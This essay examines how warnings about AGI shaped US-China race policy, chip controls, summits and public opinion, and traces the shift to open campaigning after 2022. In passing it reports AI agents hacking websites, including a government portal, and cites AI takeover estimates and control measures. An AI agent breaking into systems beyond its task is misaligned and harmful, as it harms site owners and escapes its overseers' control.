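In 2018 Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. In 2021 its members, many of them from the technology industry, reported that America was not prepared enough to compete with China. They asked for five times as much Pentagon spending on AI, closer ties between the military and AI companies, and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. Military rivalry and commerce explain these requests well enough without reference to AGI.

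The export controls of October 2022 are harder to judge. The Biden administration stopped American companies from selling China the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. Its official reasons were China's military modernisation and human rights abuses. But *WIRED* traced the key work to a few people who had overlapped at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University think tank, and at the White House science office. One was Jason Matheny, who had researched existential risk at FHI and later worked at Schmidt's commission. The think tank's funders included Open Philanthropy, which had made AI risk a priority in 2016.

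Transformer says concern about AGI partly drove the controls. In The Wire China, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who used to work at FHI, wrote more cautiously that the goal of an AGI lead had "reportedly" been part of the motive. The careers of the people involved are well documented, but their reasons are mostly inferred. The timing also counts against a large role for AGI, because Transformer dates the administration's growing concern about AGI to the release of ChatGPT, several weeks after the controls.

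The circle's influence is easier to see after ChatGPT. Officials and their advisers began to talk about "short timelines" (AGI was close), "fast takeoffs" (it would arrive suddenly) and "decisive strategic advantage" (whoever built it first could dominate the world), a phrase Bostrom had used in *Superintelligence*. These ideas became a reason to slow China's progress by restricting chips. In January 2025 Axios reporters wrote that every private conversation about AI with Biden's senior officials had come back to China.

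The ideas reached these officials through think tanks, reports and fellowships that placed AI experts in government offices, not through a frightened public. Open Philanthropy paid for some of this work, which was much closer to the quiet approach than to open campaigning. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Open Philanthropy, under its new name, so its account of the foundation's influence is probably not motivated by hostility.

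Controls on a rival's chips do not necessarily make a race more dangerous, because they may give the leader time to take more precautions. But they may also convince the rival that the leader wants to hold it back permanently.

### Writers who told Washington to win

*Situational Awareness*, a series of essays Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024, is the best evidence for the early fear that warnings about AI would speed up a race to AGI. Aschenbrenner had worked at OpenAI on how to control AI more capable than people. He expected an intelligence explosion and took seriously the risk of losing control of it, but he told Americans to build superintelligence before China could.

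He argued that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and wrote that "the free world's very survival is at stake". He expected the Chinese Communist Party to realise this eventually and try to build it. If the two countries were level, neither could risk slowing down. If America had a healthy lead, it could use some of those extra months to work on safety during the intelligence explosion, then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. He wanted a trillion-dollar programme of data centres and power stations to secure that lead.

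The imaginary defence official of 2008 could have reasoned the same way. The 2013 race model partly supports Aschenbrenner, because a longer lead makes the leader safer, but it also shows how his plan could fail. In the earlier example, a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5 gave a 40 per cent chance of disaster. If his advice lengthened the lead to 0.4 but his talk of survival raised enmity to 0.8, the chance of disaster would rise to 50 per cent.

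Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, question his other assumptions. China might attack before America finished, and might not accept American terms afterwards. An American monopoly on superintelligence could also help someone become a dictator at home. Above all, the plan works only if the American government wants to use its lead to work on safety, and Rendall and colleagues find that the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would do what people want.

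Soon after publishing the essays, Aschenbrenner started an investment fund. Transformer reported that the fund was managing more than $1.5 billion, mostly in energy, chips and data centres. He therefore gained from the building programme he recommended, though someone who sincerely believed his forecast would have made the same investments.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a similar case in October 2024. He proposed that a group of democracies develop AI quickly, deny their rivals the best chips, and offer authoritarian countries a share of the benefits in return for becoming democracies. Both men had worked on AI safety and treated the dangers of AI as a reason for their own side to stay ahead.

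Other people who feared AGI tried to use the rivalry between states to prevent any of them from building it alone. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then the chief executive of Scale AI, which sold AI services to the Pentagon. They argued that any state about to control superintelligence would threaten the survival of the others, and that a state that lost control of it would threaten everyone. Rivals would therefore sabotage such a project, starting with covert cyberattacks and perhaps going as far as strikes on data centres. They named this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

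To keep the threat from causing a war by accident, they wanted states to agree in advance on how they would escalate, make data centres more open to inspection and build them far from cities. They also proposed keeping AI chips away from terrorists and making more of them in America. They dismissed voluntary pauses by industry, arguing that governments already wanted AI for military dominance.

The strategy depends on leaders believing that superintelligence is possible and dangerous, so in this case warnings are supposed to restrain states. But the same belief could make a leader attack. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI, whether or not they are right. His co-author James Fearon doubts that AGI could ever disarm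 a nuclear power, but a leader who had read only Aschenbrenner might strike first to prevent that. Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks would be enough to stop a project, and find it hard to imagine either nuclear power bombing the other's data centres over work that looked harmless.

### A proposed Manhattan Project and a plan to win

In November 2024, five months after Aschenbrenner's essays, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, published its annual report. Its first recommendation was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The circle had worried about almost exactly this proposal, and Shulman and Armstrong had written about an "AI Manhattan Project" more than a decade earlier.

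The journalist Garrison Lovely, in *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, called the commission's evidence threadbare and repeated an observation that the commission had not asked for an "Apollo Project". The Apollo programme also raced a rival, but it ended in a public landing on the moon, whereas the Manhattan Project was secret and produced a weapon.

*Situational Awareness* may have led to the recommendation, since the order of events and the vocabulary both fit, but companies and defence officials had been making similar arguments for years. There is even less evidence that the recommendation led to action. The commission has no power to start a programme, and by late 2026 the United States had no publicly known government project to build AGI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang wrote that several "AI Manhattan Projects" were under way, but corporations funded them.

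The Trump administration made the race official policy in July 2025 with *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that officials described winning as "imperative". They promised to remove regulations, speed up data centre construction, discourage state laws on AI and buy more AI for the government, especially the military. On a simple reading, the fear had come true, since a government was weakening safety rules to win a race.

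But several of the officials responsible did not believe the warnings. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". David Sacks, who oversaw AI policy at the White House, said winning meant the world would run on American technology rather than China's. This aim is mostly commercial, and it led the administration to allow sales of some advanced Nvidia chips to China. A government racing China to AGI would be unlikely to want those sales. Because American officials talked about a race even when they did not expect AGI soon, warnings can't have been necessary for the rhetoric, although they may have intensified it under Biden.

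A demonstration of capability also mattered. On his first day in office in January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. The same day, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that rivalled the best American ones. Sacks said R1 showed that Trump had been right to revoke the order, because it had held American companies back regardless of whether China would do the same. Trump's decision can't have been a response to R1, since he had promised it during his campaign.

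Many companies wanted the same policies. OpenAI's comments on the plan mentioned China more than 30 times, including in arguments for faster approval of data centres and looser copyright rules. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues that companies and security officials use the supposed race to resist regulation of large technology firms and obtain state support. The idea of a race also appealed to both parties. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) reports that at a Senate hearing in May 2025, a leading Republican and a leading Democrat both said they wanted to beat China.

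### Whether China is racing

Ó hÉigeartaigh doubts that China is competing with the United States in a race to AGI. He argues that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". In a passage reprinted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he writes that the real race to AGI is among companies based mostly in the United States. He thinks some of the people who describe China as a competitor believe it, and that many stand to profit.

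Chinese policy partly supports this view. Officials responsible for China's main AI initiative concentrated on spreading AI through industry and did not mention AGI. In a five-year plan published in March 2026, they promised only to "explore development paths" for it. They also had not gathered the country's computing power in one place, as a state project to build AGI by current methods would probably require. Rendall and colleagues add that neither country has imposed the secrecy of the nuclear arms race. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, said in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez that he thinks the two countries are competing over how well their armed forces adopt AI, not in an arms race, because AI takes up about 1 per cent of the American defence budget.

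There is also evidence against the critics' view. The heads of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu have all said they want to build AGI, and Chinese authorities reportedly advised leading AI researchers not to travel to America. A secret state programme would leave few public traces. The critics' evidence also overlaps, because Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote a paper with the Transformer article's author, and Rendall and colleagues rely partly on his work.

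If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right, Americans wrongly imagined that Chinese officials had heard a warning about AGI and rushed to build it, and used this to argue for going faster. He also fears that this belief could come true, because Chinese leaders who keep hearing that America wants global dominance may decide they have to race. One Chinese participant at a Shanghai conference in 2025 complained that the American plan had made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules.

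### Summits, a dialogue and an accord

Some governments responded to warnings by trying to cooperate. On 30 May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Eight days later Britain announced an international summit on AI safety. At the summit, held at Bletchley Park that November, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain also wanted to attract AI companies, and its prime minister had met the heads of three of them before the statement. But the summit's subject came directly from the warnings, so this link is better documented than any link between a warning and a race.

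The cooperation did not last in that form. At the third summit, in Paris in February 2025, the United States and Britain refused to sign the declaration, and the American vice-president, JD Vance, said he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety.

The United States and China nevertheless kept talking. In November 2024, three days before the commission asked for its Manhattan Project, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while Chinese officials called it the China-US AI Dialogue.

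Accidents probably made the agreement more urgent. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* explains that concern about uncontrolled AI agents grew after OpenAI admitted that its agents had hacked into websites, including an Australian government portal. If such agents broke into Chinese infrastructure, Washington would need a quick way to convince Beijing that it hadn't ordered an attack. But the two governments were already considering official talks in the spring, before the most serious incidents, so accidents can't be the whole explanation. No published record shows which arguments persuaded either leader.

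Four days after the dialogue was announced, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on "super intelligence". The Associated Press reported that the companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety, but the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Trump had said the previous weekend that America was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Warnings had persuaded him to accept some precautions, or at least to appear to, as long as they did not slow anyone down.

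Trump took the same position when he met Xi again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi wanted the two countries to coordinate so that AI stayed under human control. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reports that Trump said AI had some negative aspects that called for great care, but rejected any "globalist" regulation of it. The next day his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had agreed that AI should not launch major military operations without a human involved. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) gives only Bessent's account and includes neither the text of the agreement nor any means of checking compliance.

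Bessent also said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department had tightened the chip controls again, this time to cover data centres abroad where Chinese companies rent computing power. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks a treaty to control AI is very unlikely for the foreseeable future. He also thinks Trump felt free to approve the talks because he was confident that America was ahead. If he is right about Trump, campaigners who tell American officials that China is about to overtake them make an agreement less likely, but those who say that neither country knows how to control AGI may not have that effect.

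## Why open campaigning returned after 2022

Campaigners now urge governments to slow AI down, which most of the AI-risk community avoided doing until 2022. That year, some of its members began asking each other why they had avoided it. This debate was well under way when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November, so ChatGPT can't have started it, but within months ChatGPT gave campaigners a huge audience.

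### Asking researchers to stop

In April 2022 a LessWrong member called lc compared AGI with Iran's nuclear programme in *What an actually pessimistic containment strategy looks like* (lc, 2022). Israel builds missile defences, but it also tries to delay an Iranian bomb through sanctions, sabotage and attempts to persuade nuclear researchers to quit. Similarly, lc argued, people who expected AGI to kill everybody should value delay, especially if they had little hope of making it safe. Yet lc had heard informally that trying to talk DeepMind's researchers out of their work was "quasi-taboo".

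lc had already tried this on EleutherAI, a non-profit collective that released large language models. After about an hour of polite argument on the group's chat server, some members admitted that publishing one of their technical posts had been a mistake. This was still private persuasion, as in the quiet approach. Only the request was new, because lc wanted the researchers to stop.

Some readers denied that there was a taboo, and one said he had been discussing the idea with people for five years. Another said he used to oppose calling for a ban because governments were struggling to limit fossil fuels even though nearly all climate scientists agreed about the harm, whereas the only acknowledged experts on AGI worked in the industry. He compared this to petroleum engineers being the only experts on the climate. He had therefore wanted to win the industry over before antagonising it. He changed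 his mind partly because his median estimate for the arrival of AGI had fallen from about 2040 to about 2030. He had also stopped assuming that a ban would become easier to get as AGI approached. On this reasoning, the quiet approach may have been right earlier, since slow persuasion makes sense only if there is time for it.

Others turned to campaigning because they despaired of technical work. In early April, Yudkowsky had told LessWrong readers that humanity would almost certainly fail to make AGI safe, and that people should aim to "die with dignity". *The case for Doing Something Else (if Alignment is doomed)* suggested that MIRI could have continued its research while telling everyone else to try something different. Yudkowsky did not yet agree, because he thought that if DeepMind and Anthropic both held back, Facebook's AI laboratory would destroy the world perhaps a year later.

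### Alexander's objections

In August 2022, Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, published *Why Not Slow AI Progress?*. It opens by imagining a "fossil fuel community" in which Greenpeace and Exxon go to the same parties (reprinted in Astral Codex Ten Podcast, *Machine Alignment Monday 8/8/22*, 2022). He thought AI safety worked like this, since two of the biggest safety teams were at DeepMind and OpenAI. He also noted that even clumsy regulation could achieve the delay some people wanted, because American restrictions on nuclear power had effectively stopped that industry.

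According to Grace's (2022) summary in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Alexander nevertheless gave three reasons to dislike the idea of slowing AI. First, a slowdown would mostly affect America and its more careful companies, so reckless or foreign developers would reach AGI first. Second, preventing that would require coordinating with the whole world, including large and frightening countries. Third, agitation would betray friends in the AI labs, whose goodwill helped ensure that companies took safety seriously.

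The last reason would have made little sense in 2005, when there were no AGI companies to offend. It arose partly because, under the quiet approach, people who worried about AGI had gone to work for the companies building it. The people who worried about AGI and the people building it also had an older reason to be friends. AI Impacts' *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community* pointed out that both groups hoped for a technological utopia and saw AI as the best tool for creating it.

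### Grace's list

Katja Grace, who runs the research group AI Impacts, published her essay on 22 December 2022, after discussing the subject with people around her for many months. She thanked 28 of them by name, including Tallinn, Muehlhauser, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who 18 months later urged America to build superintelligence before China did.

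Grace was struck by a double standard. Her friends had spent a decade and a half trying to design a perfectly good superintelligence, a wildly ambitious project, but dismissed slowing AI down as too hard to be worth much thought. Besides Alexander's objections, she had heard that:

- any delay would be short, and people would just die a few years later
- convincing even AI professors of the danger was practically impossible
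- fast progress now might be safer, because it would make later progress smoother or because safety research works best on advanced systems
- AI would reduce other risks of extinction by more than it added
- regulators did not understand advanced AI and would write the wrong rules

She suspected less respectable motives also mattered. Some people hoped AI would arrive in time to save them from dying of old age. Others found it painful to side with Luddites, enjoyed figuring out how minds work, or disliked conflict. Many treated any force that wasn't zero as if it were unlimited, so they saw no value in a regulation that wouldn't stop every dangerous project. She agreed with lc that there had been a "quasi-taboo", and thought it explained much of the silence but itself needed explaining.

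The list is good evidence that several of the early fears were still discouraging people in 2022. But Grace stressed that she had seen only a small part of a large community, and she recorded the reasons people gave her without measuring how common each one was.

### Whether a dangerous race is worth running

Grace used a simple game to test the objection about losing a race. Two players each decide whether to build AGI, and building costs one unit. If only one builds, it takes the other's ten units. Grace then added a chance that building destroys everything both players own. One player's average gains and losses are:

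| Chance of disaster if anyone builds | Only this player builds | Both build | Only the rival builds | Neither builds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9 | −1 | −10 | 0 |
| 50% | −1 | −6 | −10 | 0 |
| 100% | −11 | −11 | −10 | 0 |

If there is no danger, this is an ordinary arms race, and each player does better by building, regardless of what the other does. If disaster is certain, neither player should build. If the chance of disaster is 50 per cent, a player should build when the rival builds (a payoff of −6 rather than −10) but hold back when the rival holds back (0 rather than −1).

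With the same numbers, if *q* is the chance of disaster, building alone is worth 9 − 20*q*, and building against a rival who also builds is worth −1 − 10*q*. Whatever the rival does, building is therefore better when *q* is below 45 per cent, and holding back is better when it is above 90 per cent. In between, each player should copy the other, so persuading each that the other will stop can end the race.

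Unlike the 2013 race model, this one lets players stay out. It also assumes an enmity of 1, meaning that losing to a rival is as bad as the disaster. Rivals who would rather lose than die would have reason to hold back at lower levels of risk. Grace emphasised that her numbers were invented, but the game explains why two people who agree about China can disagree about racing, since one may put the danger at 20 per cent and the other at 95.

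She also built a spreadsheet in which players divide their effort between speed and safety, and half of one player's safety work helps the other. In one example, badly designed AGI has only a 7 per cent chance of causing doom, and the rival spends nothing on safety. A player's best choice is still to put everything into safety, because making the likely winner half safe is worth more than a chance of winning unsafely. This result depends heavily on the rival using the safety research, which a secretive government might not do.

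Alexander himself later complained, in Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, that people heard transhumanists talk about an "AI race" and repeated the phrase without examining its assumptions.

### Coordination, friends and ignorant regulators

Grace argued that coordination doesn't require the miraculous world government she thought people imagined. The whole world avoids eating sand without a treaty, because hardly anyone wants to eat it. If AGI is likely to kill its makers, spreading good information could achieve much of the coordination needed, and stigma and similar laws in different countries could add to it. She listed valuable technologies that caution had slowed, such as nuclear power, human cloning and vaccines. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against one kind of streptococcus from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium was killing 500,000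 people a year.

Vaccines are a poor comparison for a technology that might bring military dominance. In Hear This Idea's 2023 interview *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI*, the interviewer asked whether people had ever slowed something truly dangerous. Grace cited the 1970s pause in some genetic-engineering experiments, but admitted it was unclear how dangerous they had been. Biological weapons, also on her list, are closer to AGI because they might offer a military advantage, but the Soviet Union secretly kept developing them after signing the treaty banning them.

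Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher whom Grace quoted, expected a campaign for regulation to fail and to make AI researchers see safety advocates as "their enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites, whatever". Grace answered that most researchers don't want to destroy the world either, and that many of them already considered AI a serious risk to humanity's survival. She objected to calling a campaign a "defection" from friends. She thought people who feared retaliation from companies should say so rather than treat silence as a moral duty. She added that even if safety researchers had to stay friendly, billions of other people were free to campaign.

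She was least worried about ignorant regulators, because it takes understanding to make an industry work well but very little to slow it down, and badly written rules routinely do so. This partly answers Yudkowsky's argument of 2001, since a law with no engineering value could still gain time. It doesn't answer his fear that bad rules would restrict careful developers but not careless ones. One reader of the essay worried that limits might bind companies with safety teams but miss others that build the same systems without calling them AGI.

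Grace thought even two extra years could be valuable, because safety research would continue and politics might change. She concluded by tentatively supporting slowing AI, but her main point was that people had dismissed the idea without thinking about it.

### The letter, the article and the statement

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months, and asking governments to impose a moratorium if they refused. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Stuart Russell and Elon Musk, who founded xAI in March 2023. The institute had kept journalists out of its 2015 conference in Puerto Rico, but it now sought wide publicity.

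Holly Elmore of Pause AI later said in a Future of Life Institute podcast episode, *Holly Elmore on Pausing AI, Hardware Overhang, Safety Research, and Protesting*, that the institute would never have published the letter if it had listened to what "everybody" in the community was telling it. She didn't say who had given this advice or when. As a campaigner for a pause, she also had an interest in showing that the more cautious people had been wrong. But the institute plausibly did receive such advice, because Grace had been hearing the same objections a few months earlier.

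Grace signed the letter, although she thought a short pause might let lagging companies catch up and make the race closer afterwards. She argued that once the letter existed, the only question was whether it should have more support. She disagreed that campaigners have a fixed stock of credibility to save for a real emergency. She thought a warning was more like a bet, and she expected people who warned early to win it because AI would keep looking frightening enough. She also thought campaigners should ask directly for goals far outside what people consider possible, because small requests may never widen the debate.

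Yudkowsky didn't sign the letter, because he thought it asked for too little. In *TIME* magazine on 29 March, he called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, which governments should be willing to enforce by bombing a rogue data centre. He had opposed regulation in 2001, and a year before the article he had thought that restraint by the leading companies would gain very little. He still despaired of technical work and still believed that voluntary restraint by companies could not solve the problem, so he now wanted governments to bind everyone. One LessWrong reader later said that the article had "smashed the window", meaning the range of opinions people could respectably hold.

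The statement of 30 May, organised by the Center for AI Safety, said in one sentence that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Unlike the pause letter, it demanded no particular action. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei all signed it, but none of them had signed the letter asking them to stop. Publicly naming the danger clearly hadn't alienated the companies' leaders, although Alexander's third objection might suggest it would.

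ChatGPT also weakened the case for staying close to the companies. In the comments on Akash's post *Scott Alexander reacts to OpenAI's latest post*, one person blamed the safety community for creating the AGI race. Another suggested that the movement might have to set aside its "all-too-close ties to the AI industry". For these people, the old fear of a race had become a reason to speak out, because the race had already begun and silence could no longer prevent it.

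### MIRI returns to the public

MIRI cut its public outreach in 2013 to do mathematics. By the end of 2020 it had told supporters that its main research programme of recent years had largely failed. In January 2024 its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that policy and communications now came ahead of research. MIRI thought it very unlikely that anyone would solve the technical problem in time, and after the public discussion that followed ChatGPT, governments seemed more open to persuasion than MIRI had expected. That May it set a goal of convincing the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide.

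Not everyone who is pessimistic about technical research turns to politics. In a discussion of *The failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers*, one participant doubted that even 100 years of work would solve the technical problems and concluded that making people more intelligent had become much more important.

Others came to campaigning because the technical problem had come to look easier. According to *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), a post by the head of the French think tank CeSIA, the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris once thought that controlling dangerous AI would require brilliant new insights. He now has a list of about 40 measures, none of them very hard, that would deal with much of the problem, but he has become far more pessimistic about how many of them companies will adopt. His colleague Ryan Greenblatt put the risk of an AI takeover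 at about 45 per cent with present efforts and 19 per cent under a strong international agreement. These are one researcher's judgements, and he had earlier put the second figure at 7 per cent. Even so, they show why someone with technical solutions might spend his time trying to persuade politicians.

### Plain speech

Nate Soares, MIRI's president, argued in June 2025 that people who worry about AI should say exactly what they believe. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he wrote that listeners take their cue from the speaker, so a senator is more likely to take extinction seriously if an adviser treats it as an obvious and serious problem than if the adviser seems embarrassed to mention it. In September he and Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which called for an international ban on building superintelligence. One chapter, "I Don't Want to Be Alarmist",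 concerns people who see the danger but won't say so for fear of how they will sound.

Soares's argument reverses the earlier fear that alarming people would damage a speaker's standing. In 2000 Yudkowsky had told speakers to adjust how much they shocked each audience, but Soares thought that doing so made the warning look disreputable. His evidence came largely from his own conversations, and officials who agree to meet MIRI are probably more open to its message than most officials. He also believes that extinction is very likely. An adviser who puts the risk at 10 per cent can speak just as plainly but will sound less alarming and may get a different reaction.

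CeSIA's head reached a similar conclusion after two years of meeting officials. He now thought he had been wrong to let someone persuade him to remove the page about risks from CeSIA's website. About ten organisations had invited CeSIA to sign a joint submission to an international consultation. The submission referred repeatedly to "unacceptable risks" without naming one. CeSIA hesitated for two weeks, then declined and sent its own version, which named the risks. He acknowledged having an interest in the matter, since his organisation does this kind of work.

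The joint submission rested on a reasonable argument. It was meant to start a conversation with officials, and the fear was that those who disagreed about one named risk would dismiss the whole document. Others worry about losing their access to governments, which invite technical experts more readily than campaigners. In the discussion of lc's essay, one reader pointed out that governments accept drastic advice in a crisis, as they did during the coronavirus pandemic, but mostly from experts they already trust, so someone who had spent the previous years leading protests might not be consulted. Dean Ball, an American policy analyst, reported after a summit in Delhi that international officials considered talk of powerful AI impolite and slightly discrediting, because they heard "AGI" as an American imperialist idea. Yet he changed some minds there with the help of a report.

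Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, raised an objection closer to the original fear of a race. He argued that raising awareness without concrete proposals can push people into harmful projects, such as founding another OpenAI. CeSIA's head partly agreed, but thought campaigners now had plenty of specific requests to make, such as enforcement of the European Union's rules for AI companies. He also accepted that a blunt campaigner may lose access to officials, and suggested that different people do the campaigning and the work with officials. Organisations that preferred to stay discreet could invite a researcher to name the risks for them. One group had done this at events alongside the international AI summits, where policymakers heard the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy put the chance of doom at 99.999 per cent.

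## How the public, the parties and industry reacted to open warnings

Campaigners have been warning the public about AI since 2023, so we can now check two early fears against events, that people would laugh at the subject and that one party would adopt it while its rival rejected it. Most of the evidence comes from the United States, where pollsters have often asked about AI and AI companies spent heavily on the 2026 elections.

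### Support for slowing AI

In July 2023, two months after the statement on extinction, YouGov surveyed 1,001 Americans. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reported that 72 per cent preferred to slow down AI development and 8 per cent preferred to speed it up. The AI Policy Institute, which favours caution, was behind the poll and may have chosen wording that favoured its view.

Pollsters with no stake in the answer later got similar results. In February, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues surveyed 5,119 adults for the non-partisan Pew Research Center. *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reported that 63 per cent thought AI was advancing too quickly and only 2 per cent too slowly. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 55 per cent said slowing AI down would be a good thing and 13 per cent a bad thing, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms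 not doing enough*. The rest were unsure or didn't answer.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a survey of 2,051 adults that same month, reports that very few wanted to stop AI completely, partly because most thought the United States had to compete with China. Campaigners for a slower pace therefore probably have many more supporters than those calling for a complete halt.

Most people no longer seem to treat human extinction from AI as a joke. In an October 2026 poll for ABC News and the *Washington Post*, 33 per cent of Americans said the growth of AI carried a high risk of human extinction (The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*). That is too many to call the belief fringe, though more people saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computers (73 per cent) or eliminating many jobs (65 per cent). A truck driver in Minnesota mentioned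 *Terminator* to a reporter and added that "people relate to that", but his main worry was losing his job to a self-driving truck (Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026)).

As his answer shows, these polls can't measure the effect of the warnings, because people may want AI slowed over jobs, privacy or a noisy data centre nearby. The polls are evidence against the fear that open warnings would make people dismiss the subject, since support for caution remained high after more than three years of such warnings.

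### How the gap between the parties changed

Since 2021, Pew Research Center has asked people whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The table shows the share who were more concerned than excited, as reported in Pew's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026). Each party includes independents who lean towards it.

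| Year | All adults | Republicans | Democrats | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 31% | Republicans +14 |
| 2022 | 38% | 45% | 31% | Republicans +14 |
| 2023 | 52% | 59% | 46% | Republicans +13 |
| 2024 | 51% | 55% | 46% | Republicans +9 |
| 2025 | 50% | 50% | 51% | Democrats +1 |
| 2026 | 52% | 49% | 56% | Democrats +7 |

The 2025 survey covered 5,023 adults (Anderson and Bishop (2025), in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*). The survey of 22 to 28 June 2026 covered 3,488, with a margin of error of 1.8 points for the whole sample (Pew Research Center (2026)). The margin for a gap between two parties of about equal size would be roughly 4 points, so the Democrats' 7-point lead is probably real.

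The gap is half as wide as it was in 2021 and has reversed direction, but it has widened since 2025.

The largest rise in concern came between the surveys of 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT spread and campaigners published the pause letter and the statement on extinction. Concern rose by 14 points among Republicans and 15 among Democrats. The gap between the parties hardly changed that year, which suggests that the warnings did not immediately divide them. The parties moved in opposite directions only afterwards, mainly because of changes among liberal Democrats and conservative Republicans. Between 2023 and 2026, concern rose from 45 to 63 per cent among liberal Democrats and fell by 14 points among conservative Republicans. It barely changed among moderates in both parties.

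Many of these people were probably following their leaders. Trump returned to office in January 2025 and made winning the AI race official policy, which gave Republicans a reason to like AI and Democrats a reason to distrust it. The parties also switched places on other questions over the same period. In 2024, 70 per cent of Republicans and 54 per cent of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. By February 2026, this had fallen to 61 per cent of Republicans and risen to 74 per cent of Democrats, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026). Between late 2024 and August 2026, confidence that AI itself would act in the public interest fell from 56 to 44 per cent among Democrats and rose from 45 to 56 per cent among Republicans (Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but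 They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026)). But Republican concern may already have been falling before Trump took office, since it was 4 points lower in August 2024 than a year earlier.

Pew's question is about daily life, and the partisan gap is wider on questions closer to the subject of the warnings. About three-quarters of Democrats but only half of Republicans told the Associated Press and its polling partner NORC in autumn 2026 that AI was developing too fast. In the ABC poll, 40 per cent of Democrats and 24 per cent of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. In July 2023, three in four people in each party had told YouGov that AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. "Could eventually" is much easier to agree with than "high risk", so the two polls don't show exactly how much opinion has shifted. Still, the change from no gap to one of 16 points is the best evidence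 that belief in extinction risk is starting to signal which party someone supports.

Republican voters nevertheless remain more worried than their president. In June and July 2026, 58 per cent of them said the government had done too little to regulate AI, as did 80 per cent of Democrats, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Both figures were slightly higher than in the spring, though the overall rise could be due to chance. Neither party had won the public's trust on the issue, which a Republican pollster called "up for grabs". In an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters in early March, 20 per cent said the Republicans were better at handling AI and 19 per cent said the Democrats were, as reported in Newsmax's *Poll* (2026).

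A treaty could be harder to agree on than a domestic law. In June 2024, 75 per cent of each party preferred a careful approach over being the first country to have extremely powerful AI, in another AI Policy Institute poll (TIME, *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition*). Two years later, 54 per cent of Republicans but only 34 per cent of Democrats said it was extremely or very important for America to lead the world in AI (Pew Research Center, *What Americans think about the global AI race*, 2026). In May 2026, about six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, while about six in ten Republicans wanted it to act alone (Fox News, 2026).

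### Experiments with risk messages

Experiments can separate the effect of a warning from everything else people hear about AI, which polls can't do. The largest such experiment concerns an objection from researchers who study AI's present harms, such as biased decisions. Many of them argued that talk of extinction would distract people from those harms. If so, open campaigning would turn natural allies into opponents.

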